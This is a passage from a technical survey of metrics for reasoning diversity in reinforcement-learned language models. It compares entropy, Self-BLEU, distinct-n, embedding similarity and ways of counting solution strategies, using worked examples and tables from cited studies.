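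A high correlation within a training run is easy to get. If entropy falls at every checkpoint, for example, its Spearman correlation with the number of training steps remaining is 1. N-gram diversity followed entropy in all four runs, including the one in which the reward pushed entropy up, which is better evidence that the two are linked. But the reward acts on the distribution over every token, so the experiment mainly confirms that choosing tokens more randomly produces more varied word sequences.

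Entropy had no such steady relationship with accuracy. Jin and colleagues also correlated it with the average accuracy of 64 attempts and with pass@64.

| Benchmark | Entropy and average accuracy | Entropy and pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
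| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

On the five mathematics benchmarks, entropy was only weakly related to the success of a typical attempt but consistently positively correlated with pass@64, which makes sense if variety helps only when many attempts are allowed. The −0.89 correlation for programming may be another case of two quantities merely changing over the same training period. The models trained only on mathematics, and their programming improved somewhat while their entropy fell.

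In the same study, final entropy varied about sixtyfold across 19 ways of training this model, from 0.015 to 0.88, while average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks stayed between 42.2 and 45.7 percent. The two variants with the lowest entropy did have the lowest pass@64, about 68 percent compared with 74 percent for ordinary GRPO.

### Self-BLEU and cosine against distinct-2

Li, Goncharova and colleagues come closest to computing all three main metrics on the same outputs. They compared GRPO with ProGRPO, their confidence-weighted variant, and got these values for correct solutions to AIME 2024.

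| Metric | GRPO | ProGRPO | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0.930 | 0.675 | ProGRPO |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.973 | 0.923 | ProGRPO |
| Distinct-2 | 0.169 | 0.144 | GRPO |

Token entropy on AIME 2024 was also higher for ProGRPO, and only distinct-2 was lower. Li, Goncharova and colleagues take this to mean that ProGRPO varies the structure and meaning of its reasoning more than its word sequences. That is hard to reconcile with the Self-BLEU result, since Self-BLEU measures only overlap in word sequences and changed the most. One minus Self-BLEU rose more than fourfold, from 0.07 to 0.33, while the average cosine distance rose less than threefold.

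A simpler explanation is that distinct-2 also falls when an output repeats itself, whereas Self-BLEU measures only overlap between outputs. Two copies of A1 ("sum the list by pairing the ends to get 55") have a Self-BLEU of 1 and a distinct-2 of 0.50, because 9 of their 18 word pairs are different. If one output instead consists of "count the pairs" written four times and another of "apply a formula" written four times, they share no words, so their Self-BLEU is 0. But only 6 of their 22 word pairs are different, so their distinct-2 is 0.27. The second set is therefore more diverse by Self-BLEU and less diverse by distinct-2. Longer solutions reuse more of their own phrases, so ProGRPO could produce this pattern just by writing longer solutions.

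The two models also solved different problems. In the accuracy results for Qwen2.5-7B, the GRPO model solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 32 attempts, and the ProGRPO model solved 16. If the diversity figures describe the same outputs, at least half of the problems behind ProGRPO's scores are ones GRPO never solved. Those problems are probably harder, and models may write less uniform solutions to hard problems. ProGRPO's Self-BLEU and cosine similarity could then be lower even if, on the problems both models solved, its solutions were as similar to one another as GRPO's. Comparing equal numbers of correct outputs on those shared problems would show how much of the gap is real.

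### Three metrics on twelve models

Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, provide a much larger comparison. They started from two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and trained each in eleven ways. For every resulting model they drew eight outputs per problem on six mathematics benchmarks and computed three scores, all of which rise with diversity:

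- equation diversity, the number of different equations divided by the total number
- lexical diversity, a version of distinct-n that corrects for the amount of text, averaged over n from 1 to 5
- embedding diversity, the average cosine distance with the encoder BGE-M3

The three metrics agree on plain GRPO. It lowered every score on every benchmark at both model sizes, whether the scores covered all outputs or only the correct ones.

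The picture is less tidy for methods meant to increase diversity. These are averages over the six benchmarks for the smaller model.

| Training method | Equation | Lexical | Embedding | Accuracy of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.513 | 0.480 | 0.080 | 20.9% |
| GRPO | 0.442 | 0.388 | 0.057 | 24.8% |
| Unlikely | 0.397 | 0.317 | 0.133 | 16.4% |
| R1-Zero-Div | 0.987 | 0.594 | 0.202 | 5.3% |
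| DQO | 0.722 | 0.676 | 0.457 | 14.7% |

Across all twelve models of this size, the rankings by equation diversity and lexical diversity have a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Embedding diversity correlates with the other two at only 0.63 and 0.64. Most of that gap comes from the model trained with Unlikely, a method that reduces the reward for outputs that already have high probability under the model. Excluding that model raises the two correlations to 0.93 and 0.94.

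R1-Zero-Div, the entropy-based method of Yao and colleagues, produced a model that rarely solved anything and whose equations were almost all different. Its other two diversity scores were also above the starting model's, though below DQO's. The metrics disagree when only correct outputs are scored. On MATH-500, the model's equation diversity was then 0.993, against 0.324 for GRPO, but its lexical diversity was 0.327, below GRPO's 0.357. Equation diversity is a ratio that can be close to 1 even when the outputs contain little mathematics. It is exactly 1 if two correct outputs contain one equation each and the equations differ. Garbled notation also raises the ratio, because errors seldom repeat exactly. Either could explain the result, and reading a few outputs would probably show which. When the same method was applied to the larger model, all three scores stayed within 0.012 of the starting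 model's and accuracy improved slightly, so the extreme values seem to come from a training run that went wrong.

DQO rewards a model for spreading out its embeddings, so its high embedding diversity is no surprise. On MATH-500, the smaller DQO model scored 0.444 on all outputs but 0.049 on correct ones, the same as the starting model. Its other two scores on correct outputs were below the starting model's. Nearly all of the extra spread came from wrong answers. This was not so for the larger DQO model, whose correct outputs still scored 0.128 against 0.056 for its starting model. (These comparisons are approximate, because each model's correct outputs come from a somewhat different set of problems.)

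Unlikely is the most puzzling of the three, because its scores conflict even among correct outputs. For the larger model on MATH-500, it had lower equation diversity than GRPO (0.225 against 0.316), but higher lexical diversity (0.412 against 0.348) and more than twice the embedding diversity (0.080 against 0.033). Judged by cosine similarity alone, the model would look like a success. Perhaps it learned to put unusual text around the same calculations, which would earn a reward for improbable outputs without any new mathematics.

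The tables also show the metrics disagreeing about the effect of errors. When Li, Galhotra and Cardie removed the starting models' wrong outputs, embedding diversity fell, as expected, but lexical diversity rose. Both changes occurred on all six benchmarks at both sizes. Lexical diversity may have risen because wrong outputs are more rambling and repetitive. Removing them also leaves less text, and the correction for length may not fully offset that. So a rise in errors can increase embedding diversity while reducing lexical diversity.

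### A distribution and a finite sample

Token entropy can also disagree with the metrics that compare outputs. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, points out that entropy is a property of the distribution a model samples from, whereas Self-BLEU, distinct-n and cosine similarity are properties of the few outputs sampled. Yang uses the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Llama models trained only to continue text had a branching factor of around 12, compared with around 1.2 for their instruction-trained versions.

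In practice Yang also estimates the branching factor from samples. A single long output can be enough, because the average of −ln p for the tokens drawn settles close to the average entropy. Self-BLEU requires at least two outputs because it compares them with each other.

Yang illustrates the difference with two invented cases. In the first, a model chooses between two near-synonyms with equal probability, and nearly the same text follows either way. In the second, one token has a probability of 99 percent, and the other, at 1 percent, leads to a completely different text. Entropy is far higher in the first case and almost zero in the second, and Yang concludes that Self-BLEU ranks the two cases in the opposite order.

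To work out numerically when this holds, suppose the two synonyms appear in the middle of otherwise identical outputs, the rare output shares no words with the usual one, and the score is BLEU with K = 4, averaged over pairs.

| | Two synonyms | Rare branch |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the choice, in nats | 0.69 | 0.056 |
| Branching factor at that token | 2 | 1.06 |
| Expected pairwise Self-BLEU, 100-word outputs | 0.987 | 0.980 |
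| Expected pairwise Self-BLEU, 20-word outputs | 0.929 | 0.980 |

The order reverses by a small margin with 100-word outputs. With 20-word outputs, one synonym affects a larger part of the text, and both measures rate the first case as more diverse.

A researcher who draws eight samples also usually sees a value other than the expected one, because the set lacks the rare output 92 percent of the time. All eight outputs are then the same, Self-BLEU is 1, and the second case looks less diverse than the first by either measure. When the rare output appears once, it scores 0 in 7 of the 28 pairs and the average drops to 0.75. Two researchers sampling the same model could therefore report Self-BLEU scores of 1 and 0.75, while the entropy of the choice would be 0.056 for both.

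Yang also looked for the relationship in real outputs, using distinct-n instead of Self-BLEU. The correlation with the branching factor was strongly positive for some combinations of model and task, strongly negative for others, and absent for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on Cognac, a task in which the model must write about a topic while avoiding certain words. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), the paper behind that chapter of the dissertation, reports the same result. Yang at one point calls the correlation weak, but "inconsistent" is more accurate, since strong correlations of opposite sign can average out to a weak one.

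This is consistent with the correlation of 0.88 that Jin and colleagues found. They changed the training of one model and kept the prompts fixed, so entropy changed a lot while little else did. Within one trained model on one task, most of the variation probably comes from the prompts, which also affect the length and repetitiveness of the outputs. A correlation over the course of training therefore does not justify using entropy to decide which of two prompts gets more varied answers.

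Yang adds that two models can produce equally diverse samples even if their distributions have nothing in common. For example, one model might always add the numbers from 1 to 10 by pairing the ends and another might always use the formula, each in eight wordings. It is doubtful that this favours the branching factor, as Yang claims, because the branching factor is also a single number that leaves out which outputs are probable, and it could easily be the same for both models.

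### Why the metrics usually move together

Training with RLVR tends to make a model more certain about mathematical text in general. Jin and colleagues found that entropy over the words of the prompts, which the model does not choose, fell during training too, and fell more for AIME problems than for IF-Eval instructions. Training also raised the probabilities the model assigned to both its right and its wrong outputs, and narrowed the gap between them.

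When a model becomes more certain in general, its token entropy falls. It also repeats its most likely phrases more often, which raises Self-BLEU and makes the embeddings of its outputs more similar. All three metrics then indicate a loss of diversity, whether or not the model has lost any strategies. Token entropy falls almost as much when the model loses only variety in wording as when it also loses strategies, because the choice of strategy contributes so little to it. Self-BLEU and cosine similarity might separate these two cases better if the strategies use different vocabulary, but solutions to one problem share so much text that the difference could still be small.

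The way training removes variety does not protect strategies more than wording. Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated GRPO on a list of 300 complete responses, of which two groups of 20 were correct and equally probable. Both groups earned the same reward, yet random variation in which responses were sampled made one group more probable and the other less. They then ran 900 simulations that included groups of unequal size. In 832 of them, one group became so improbable that an update would contain fewer than one sample of it on average, and only 2.6 percent of those recovered within the next 200 updates. The simulation does not distinguish strategy from wording, so the two groups could represent two strategies or two ways of phrasing one strategy. Any rare behaviour is at risk, so wording and strategy may well become less varied together. Agreement among the metrics cannot confirm this, because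 they would also agree if only the wording became less varied.

Diversity metrics can also rise together because a model has learned little. Li, Galhotra and Cardie propose adaptive replay, which stores correct solutions from the starting model and trains on them again when the current model has become less likely to write them. Without the rule that decides when to replay, all three diversity scores rose for the larger model, with equation diversity going from 0.435 to 0.476. But that model had changed little from the starting model, and its accuracy on a single attempt was 38.5 percent, compared with 41.2 percent with the rule.

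Temperature is the other common cause. A higher temperature makes the next-token probabilities more even at every step, so token entropy rises and both Self-BLEU and cosine similarity usually fall. Ahmed and colleagues, whose models generate an intent before the response, apply the chain rule to intents instead of strategies. They show that as the temperature of the response step grows without limit, the response stops depending on the intent, so the choice of intent adds nothing to the entropy of the responses. They measure diversity by grouping responses that imply one another, and they concede that this does not fully separate conceptual differences from paraphrase.

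Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence when one of them is of a different kind. On MATH500, Chen and colleagues found that their training method, GCPO, improved Self-BLEU, Self-ROUGE, distinct-1, pass@16 and an LLM judge's diversity rating, which they use to capture differences in reasoning rather than in wording. But the judge's rating also rose with the sampling temperature while accuracy fell. When they removed the part of the method that ties diversity to correctness, the rating fell only from 2.58 to 2.47, while single-attempt accuracy fell from 49.0 to 43.6 percent.

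### How each metric responds to a single change

Several things usually change at once, so the table below shows how each metric responds to one change with everything else held fixed. Some of these responses come from experiments and others only from definitions and worked examples.

The experimental evidence on how cosine similarity responds to wording and strategy is thin. It consists of three solutions from Lee and colleagues, in which the two that used the same strategy were further apart than the two that shared notation. The Self-BLEU entries in the wording and strategy rows are based on the three short answers A1, A2 and B.

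The effect of length on token entropy is better established than its effects on average cosine similarity and Self-BLEU, which are inferred from how encoders average over a text and how Self-BLEU matches phrases. In Yang's experiments, the branching factor usually fell as an output went on, in both base and instruction-trained models, so longer outputs should have lower average token entropy.

Wrong answers raise average token entropy, as Yu and colleagues found, and embedding distance, as both Karouzos and colleagues and the replay tables show. It is reasonable to guess that they also lower Self-BLEU, since wrong solutions differ from one another in more ways, but this is uncertain because lexical diversity falls in the replay tables.

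Suppose one of 32 outputs, each 500 tokens long, is an outlier. It belongs to 31 of the 496 pairs, or 6 percent. If the other outputs have cosines of 0.97 with one another and 0.50 with the outlier, the average cosine similarity falls from 0.97 to 0.94. Self-BLEU, with each output scored against all the others, falls by at most 3 percent of its value, because only the outlier's own score drops. If the outlier came from a branch with a probability of 1 percent, the token choice at that branch adds 0.0001 nats to the average token entropy.

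| Change in the outputs | Average cosine similarity | Average token entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase only | Falls (measured, one example) | Rises (reasoned) | Falls (reasoned) |
| New strategy in the same words | Barely falls (measured, one example) | Barely rises (reasoned) | Barely falls (reasoned) |
| Longer outputs | Probably rises (reasoned) | Falls (measured) | Rises, mostly at low n-gram orders (reasoned) |
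| More wrong answers | Falls (measured) | Rises (measured) | Probably falls (reasoned) |
| One rare outlier among 32 | Falls slightly, if the sample includes it (reasoned) | Almost no change (reasoned) | Falls very slightly, if the sample includes it (reasoned) |

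## Counting distinct strategies directly

Average cosine similarity, token entropy and Self-BLEU are substitutes for reading the solutions and counting the strategies in them. Some researchers count strategies directly, using labels from people, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to group solutions), or embedding clusters checked against human labels. Each procedure takes more work or compute than the three metrics and introduces its own errors. But without such labels, nobody can tell whether a metric measures differences in strategy or only in wording.

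### What makes two strategies different

Lee and colleagues say that two correct solutions to the same problem use different strategies if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structure, meaning how the solution sets up the problem, for example by defining an auxiliary function or by substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical theorems about figures

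The word "meaningfully" leaves room for judgement, as one of the paper's examples shows. The problem is to find the length of CD, the line that bisects the angle at C in a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. The paper prints six correct solutions from one model. All six start with the angle bisector theorem, which gives AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then use a standard formula for the length of a bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem (which relates the length of a line from a corner to the sides of the triangle), and one uses the law of cosines twice.

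Counting by tools gives three strategies. A stricter reader would count two, because the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem. A reader who thinks the shared first step is the main idea would count one. None of the six takes the shortest route. The triangle has a right angle at B, so Pythagoras's theorem gives CD² = 4² + 12² = 160.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, instead group solutions by the decisive step, the one that determines the form of the argument, and give each solution exactly one label. They define the labels separately for each problem, because a label such as "casework" can describe quite different arguments in different problems.

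Choosing the decisive step can be difficult. One of their problems asks for the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n, and then for the smallest m such that p² divides m⁴ + 1. The prime is 17, and solutions differ in how they find it, solve the equation modulo 17, and extend those answers to 17² = 289. Yang and colleagues label only the last step and list three strategies for it: a binomial expansion, Hensel's lemma and primitive roots. Here the binomial expansion and Hensel's lemma lead to the same linear equation, so Lee and colleagues' definition might well put them in one group.

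Strategy counts from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the studies draw the line between strategies in the same place.

### Labels from people

Lee and colleagues built their human labels as follows.

1. They sampled solutions to multi-strategy problems from three base models and discarded any with a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.
2. They sorted the remaining solutions themselves, and kept a problem only if one model's solutions gave two pairs with the same strategy and two with different strategies. This left 80 pairs from 20 problems.
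3. They showed each pair to two of 17 annotators, graduate students with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, who chose "same" or "different" without seeing the researchers' own labels.
4. They settled the disagreements themselves.

The annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80 percent). Half of the pairs were meant to be "same" and half "different", so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and here it is about 0.6. Agreement was 91 percent for intermediate algebra (kappa about 0.8) but only 67 percent for geometry and for counting and probability (about 0.3). The definition therefore works fairly well in algebra, but in the other two areas two readers often disagree about whether a pair of solutions uses one strategy or two.

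Agreement is probably higher than it would be for random pairs, because in step 2 the researchers kept only problems where they could find clear examples of both kinds.

Human labelling does not scale to whole sample sets. Grouping 64 solutions by comparing every pair takes 2,016 judgements, and doing that for 150 problems takes about 300,000. Researchers therefore have people check an automatic procedure or build a reusable list of strategies.

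### A list of strategies for 80 competition problems

Yang and colleagues chose 80 problems from the American competitions AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME, and collected human solutions from the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) website, where enthusiasts post and discuss them. They sorted the solutions into 217 strategies, an average of 2.7 per problem. They deliberately included 13 problems with only one recorded strategy.

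Two pairs of coders independently labelled 30 of the problems. The coders often used different names for the same strategy, so the researchers first matched the names within each problem, then checked whether both coders had marked each matched strategy the same way, as present or absent. The coders' labels agreed 93.3 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.865. This is not directly comparable with the 80 percent for Lee and colleagues' annotators, because matching removes some of the disagreement about where one strategy ends and the next begins.

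A researcher needs a reference list to count the known strategies a model missed, because the model's own outputs contain only the strategies it found. Yang and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026. Each model solved every problem once in the ordinary way, then was asked in a second prompt for several distinct strategies. The last column covers a balanced subset of 20 problems with 55 reference strategies, on which the researchers ran the second prompt three times.

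| Model | Problems solved, ordinary prompt | Reference strategies found, of 217 | Found on 20 problems in one run, then in three, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 150 | 35, 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 130 | 28, 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 128 | 28, 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 100 | 25, 30 |

The four models solved nearly every problem, but individually they found only 46 to 69 percent of the human strategies. Together they found 175, or 81 percent, including 97 percent of the algebra strategies and 72 percent of the geometry ones. Repeating the prompt uncovered more strategies, but the gains shrank each time.

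The models also produced 50 valid strategies that were not on the list. Fifteen of these came from the 13 problems with a single recorded strategy, so some of the apparent originality comes from having so few strategies on record. Conversely, the human solutions are public and may have been in the models' training data, which would make their strategies easier to reproduce.

These figures describe what a model can list when asked for alternatives, not how varied its outputs are when it answers the same ordinary prompt many times. A model that can list four strategies for a problem could still use the same one in all 32 samples.

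Two AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, produced most of the labels for the models' 924 solutions, using the reference strategies and four worked examples. They agreed on the strategy 85 percent of the time, and people settled the 184 cases with a disagreement. People also reviewed a sample of the cases in which the AI coders agreed, and their strategy labels matched the AI labels 85 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 also labelled its own solutions, which could have introduced a bias.

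### An LLM judge that sorts solutions into groups

Lee and colleagues automate the sorting with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They first select problems with at least three workable strategies. GPT-5.2 writes four plans for each problem, the small model Qwen3-4B tries each plan eight times, and a plan is kept if at least one attempt is correct. GPT-5.2 then checks whether at least three of the remaining plans are different. On 50 problems with human labels, this check had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.87. Processing all 7,500 problems in the MATH training set cost about $110.

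The judge then groups the correct solutions to each selected problem.

1. Split the solutions into chunks of at most eight.
2. Have the judge sort each chunk into groups, and give each group a name and a one- or two-sentence description of its main idea.
3. Pick one representative from each group and have the judge sort the representatives.
4. Assign every solution to the final group of its representative.

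For 64 solutions, this takes nine calls to the judge. Labelling up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems costs about $7 per model evaluated.

In early trials, the judge split solutions too finely, separating ones that shared an idea but differed in notation, formatting, an extra verification step or an equivalent reformulation. Under the final prompt, the judge must not create a new group for such differences and should merge when in doubt. Two solutions should usually go together if one sentence can explain why both work. Before answering, the judge must review every pair of groups and merge any that differ only in execution.

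These rules make the count conservative, and chunking also tends to lower it. Step 3 can merge groups that step 2 separated, but no later step can split a group that step 2 wrongly merged.

The rules could also change how the judge groups two of the short answers about adding the numbers from 1 to 10. Under the one-sentence test, the judge might group A1 (pairing the ends) with B (the formula), as a strict reader might.

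The prompt was finished before the judge was run on the 80 human-labelled pairs, and the judge's labels matched the human ones on 68 of them, or 85 percent. It differed on only two of the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed. On the 16 disputed pairs, it matched the researchers' decision just six times, fewer than expected from random guessing. The judge is therefore reliable in clear cases but often disagrees with the researchers on disputed ones.

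Lee and colleagues repeated the work with a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Like the first judge, it matched 68 of the 80 pairs, but its errors followed a different pattern. It matched 57 of the 64 clear pairs and 11 of the 16 disputed ones.

The choice of judge can change how models rank. GPT-5.2 and Claude both counted strategies for five versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one untrained and four trained with different reinforcement learning methods. Both gave the untrained version the highest count (2.30 strategies per 16 correct solutions with GPT-5.2, and 2.13 with Claude), so they agreed that training reduced the number of strategies. But they ranked the training methods differently. The trained version that GPT-5.2 ranked first among the four, with 1.88, came last with Claude, at 1.71. Another trained version's count differed by 0.24 between the judges.

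### Judging two solutions at a time

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, use a simpler judge. GPT-4o reads two solutions and decides whether they use different strategies. The software takes the 16 outputs for a prompt in order and compares each with one representative of every existing group. An output joins a group if the judge finds a match, and otherwise starts a new one. This takes from 15 calls, if all outputs match, to 120, if they are all different.

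This procedure assumes that similarity is transitive, meaning that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. That assumption can fail in the triangle problem. A judge could reasonably match the bisector formula with Stewart's theorem, because one follows from the other. It could also match Stewart's theorem with the law of cosines, because the usual proof of the theorem applies the law of cosines twice. But it might still separate the bisector formula from the law of cosines. The three solutions would then form one group if the one using Stewart's theorem comes first, but two groups if the one using the bisector formula does. Counting outputs beyond a cosine threshold depends on order in the same way.

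The prompt also makes finer distinctions than Lee and colleagues' does. Two solutions that share a general approach still count as different if crucial intermediate steps differ. Lee and colleagues' two discriminant solutions, which differ only in their algebra, could therefore count as different under this prompt.

Rahman and colleagues report kappas of 0.75 and 0.65 between LLM judges deciding whether an output's reasoning supports its final answer. These kappas do not measure how reliable the strategy labels are.

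Checking whether the reasoning supports the answer matters when counting strategies. During reinforcement learning on eight mathematics problems, a Llama model's outputs used more diverse strategies than the Qwen models' outputs, but its reasoning often failed to support its answers. When the researchers counted only outputs whose reasoning did support the answer, Llama's advantage disappeared. A judge can assign a strategy to almost any text that looks like a solution, including one that reached the right answer by luck or from memory.

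### Embedding clusters with a tested threshold

Fu and colleagues group solutions without a judge. They delete the final answers, pool the correct solutions of the models under comparison, and embed each solution with gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. They then cluster the solutions to each problem by average linkage. Every solution starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average cosine distance between their members. It stops when that distance exceeds a threshold, and each remaining cluster counts as one strategy.

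Unlike a cosine threshold picked by hand, this clustering threshold was fitted to human labels. Two mathematics faculty members labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, without knowing which training method had produced each solution, and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. The researchers chose the threshold that best reproduced the labels on one part of these data, and fixed it before comparing any models. On separate pairs, 88 percent of the pairs that the algorithm clustered together were labelled as using the same strategy (a precision of 0.88), and the algorithm clustered together 84 percent of the pairs with that label (a recall of 0.84).

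Those two figures are encouraging, but their meaning depends on how many of the test pairs used the same strategy. If 80 percent did, an algorithm that put every solution in one cluster would have a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score, which combines the two, would be 0.89, higher than the real clusters' 0.86. If only half did, that algorithm would score 0.67, far below the real clusters. A study that reports precision and recall should therefore also report how many pairs used the same strategy and how many used different ones.

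Using one threshold for all problems is another weakness. Solutions to a short algebra exercise may all lie close together even when their strategies differ, while two geometry solutions with the same strategy may lie far apart because they label the figure differently. Fu and colleagues describe their clusters as an operational proxy for strategies. The clusters depend on an encoder, so they are somewhat sensitive to wording, and a threshold tested on one model's solutions may not suit another's.

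Once the labels exist, though, the method needs only one embedding per solution and no paid judge, and it returns the same groups each time.

### From groups to a number

Suppose eight correct solutions to a problem are grouped by strategy into sets of 5, 2 and 1. The simplest summary is the number of strategies, three. But that number grows with the sample size and gives a strategy seen once the same weight as one seen five times.

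Lee and colleagues use cov@N, the expected number of different strategies among N correct solutions drawn from a model. To estimate it, take all M correct solutions to a problem, where M is at least N, and let n_i be the size of group i. A random subset of N solutions misses group i only if it comes entirely from the M − n_i solutions outside that group. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is 0 when b is larger than a. Then

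cov@N = Σ_i [1 − C(M − n_i, N) / C(M, N)].

For the groups of 5, 2 and 1, take N = 4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 subsets of four.

- Group of 5: only three solutions lie outside it, so every subset of four includes at least one member. It contributes 1.
- Group of 2: C(6, 4) = 15 subsets miss it, so it contributes 1 − 15/70 = 0.79.
- Group of 1: C(7, 4) = 35 subsets miss it, so it contributes 1 − 35/70 = 0.50.

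The total is 2.29. Four correct solutions from this model would be expected to contain about 2.3 strategies.

The estimate is unbiased because any four of the eight solutions are a random draw of four correct solutions, and the formula averages over all such draws. We can therefore use it to compare a model with 60 correct solutions to one with 20, as long as N is the same for both. The estimate assumes that a solution's label doesn't depend on which other solutions the judge is given with it, which is only approximately true of an LLM judge. Lee and colleagues set N to 16.

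The Hill number, named after the ecologist M. O. Hill, is the other common summary. In its usual form, called order 1, it is the exponential of the entropy of the group shares:

Hill number = exp(−Σ_i s_i ln s_i), where s_i is group i's share of the solutions.

The shares here are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, the entropy is 0.90 nats, and the Hill number is 2.46. The Hill number is the number of equally common strategies that would give the same entropy. The effective number of strategies that Yu, Li and Wu used to compare training algorithms is the same quantity. For a model trained with GRPO, Fu and colleagues found an average of 2.31 clusters among eight correct solutions per problem, but a Hill number of only 1.97, because the largest cluster held 68 percent of the solutions. Both numbers were somewhat higher with their own training method, VEPO.

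Like the Vendi Score, the Hill number cannot exceed the number of solutions scored, so a fair comparison needs the same number of correct solutions from each model.

Rahman and colleagues rescale the Hill number to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by the number of groups minus 1. The result measures how evenly the outputs are spread over the strategies found, so it can fall when a model finds a new strategy.

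| Group sizes | Number of groups | cov@4 | Hill number | Rescaled Hill number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 2 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, 3, 1 | 3 | 2.41 | 2.65 | 0.82 |
| 5, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.29 | 2.46 | 0.73 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 0.54 |

The second row differs from the first only in that one solution uses a third strategy. The count, cov@4 and the Hill number all rise, but the rescaled score falls from 1.00 to 0.82.

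Labelling errors affect these numbers more than the agreement rates suggest. Suppose 16 solutions all use one strategy, and a judge has a 5 percent chance of wrongly putting each of them in a group of its own. It would still label about 90 percent of the pairs correctly, but it would create 0.8 false groups on average, raising cov@16 from 1 to 1.8. This error is larger than the difference between the untrained and trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B. The Hill number is more robust, since a single false group among 16 solutions raises it only from 1 to 1.26. This is a good reason to report both measures, and to prefer a judge that merges too much over one that splits too much.

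### Whether covering more strategies helps

Lee and colleagues found that candidate sets of equal size did better when they covered more strategies. Each set contained 4, 8 or 16 solutions, split equally among one, two or four plans that the solutions followed. These plans were chosen at random from the selection stage. A single solution was equally likely to be right whether its set used one, two or four plans, so any difference had to come from the mix of plans.

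These are the percentages of problems answered correctly with sets of 16.

| Model | How the answer is chosen | One strategy | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Majority vote | 58.1 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Best-scored solution | 67.0 | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Majority vote | 45.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Best-scored solution | 46.5 | 51.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Majority vote | 65.2 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
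| GPT-4o-mini | Best-scored solution | 72.6 | 76.3 | 78.8 |

"Best-scored" means that a separate model rated every step of each solution, and the answer came from the solution whose lowest step rating was highest. In most rows, the second strategy added more than the third and fourth together. For Llama, a majority vote over four solutions with four strategies was right 45.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than a vote over 16 solutions with one strategy. The share of problems with at least one correct solution in the set also rose, by four to eight percentage points.

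A simple case shows why this happens. Suppose a model succeeds 90 percent of the time with one strategy and 10 percent of the time with another, and nobody knows which is better. Four attempts at a randomly chosen strategy produce at least one correct solution 67 percent of the time, because half the time all four use the worse strategy. Two attempts at each strategy do so 99 percent of the time. The average attempt succeeds half the time in both cases, but attempts that share a strategy are more likely to fail together.

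The experiment favours diversity in one respect, because the plans came from a much stronger model and the researchers had already checked that a small model could carry them out. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, going from one to four strategies in sets of 16 raised the majority-vote result by 2.4 points, compared with 6.4 in the main experiment. The best-scored result rose by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit in the main experiment may therefore have depended on good plans from the stronger model.

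Lee and colleagues also found that a strategy helps only if the model can carry it out. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in one response. One copy learned from examples with three different strategies, the other from examples with one strategy written in three formats. Both copies were about equally accurate when asked for a single solution. On problems whose alternative strategies Qwen3-4B could carry out, the strategy-trained copy was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the format-trained one. On 30 problems whose alternatives only a stronger model could carry out, the advantage was 3.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

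The mechanism in this second experiment may not be spreading risk across strategies. On OlympiadBench, the strategy-trained copy had at least one correct solution in 69.8 percent of its responses, and on average 67.6 percent of its solutions were correct. So when one of its three solutions was right, the others almost always were too. Solutions written one after another in the same response are not independent attempts, and the model may have adjusted the later ones to match the first.

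## How well the metrics track differences in strategy

Researchers can test a diversity metric by having people or an LLM judge label solutions by strategy, then checking whether the metric rates sets with more strategies as more diverse. The first tests of this kind used everyday language and checked whether a metric responds to meaning or only to wording.

### Form and content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, distinguished diversity of form (wording and sentence structure) from diversity of content. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, making their content as different as possible, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. Both sets vary in form, but only the first varies in content. For each of three tasks, they collected 200 sets and measured the Spearman correlation between a metric's scores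 and the type of set. The highest possible correlation is 0.87 because there are only two types.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
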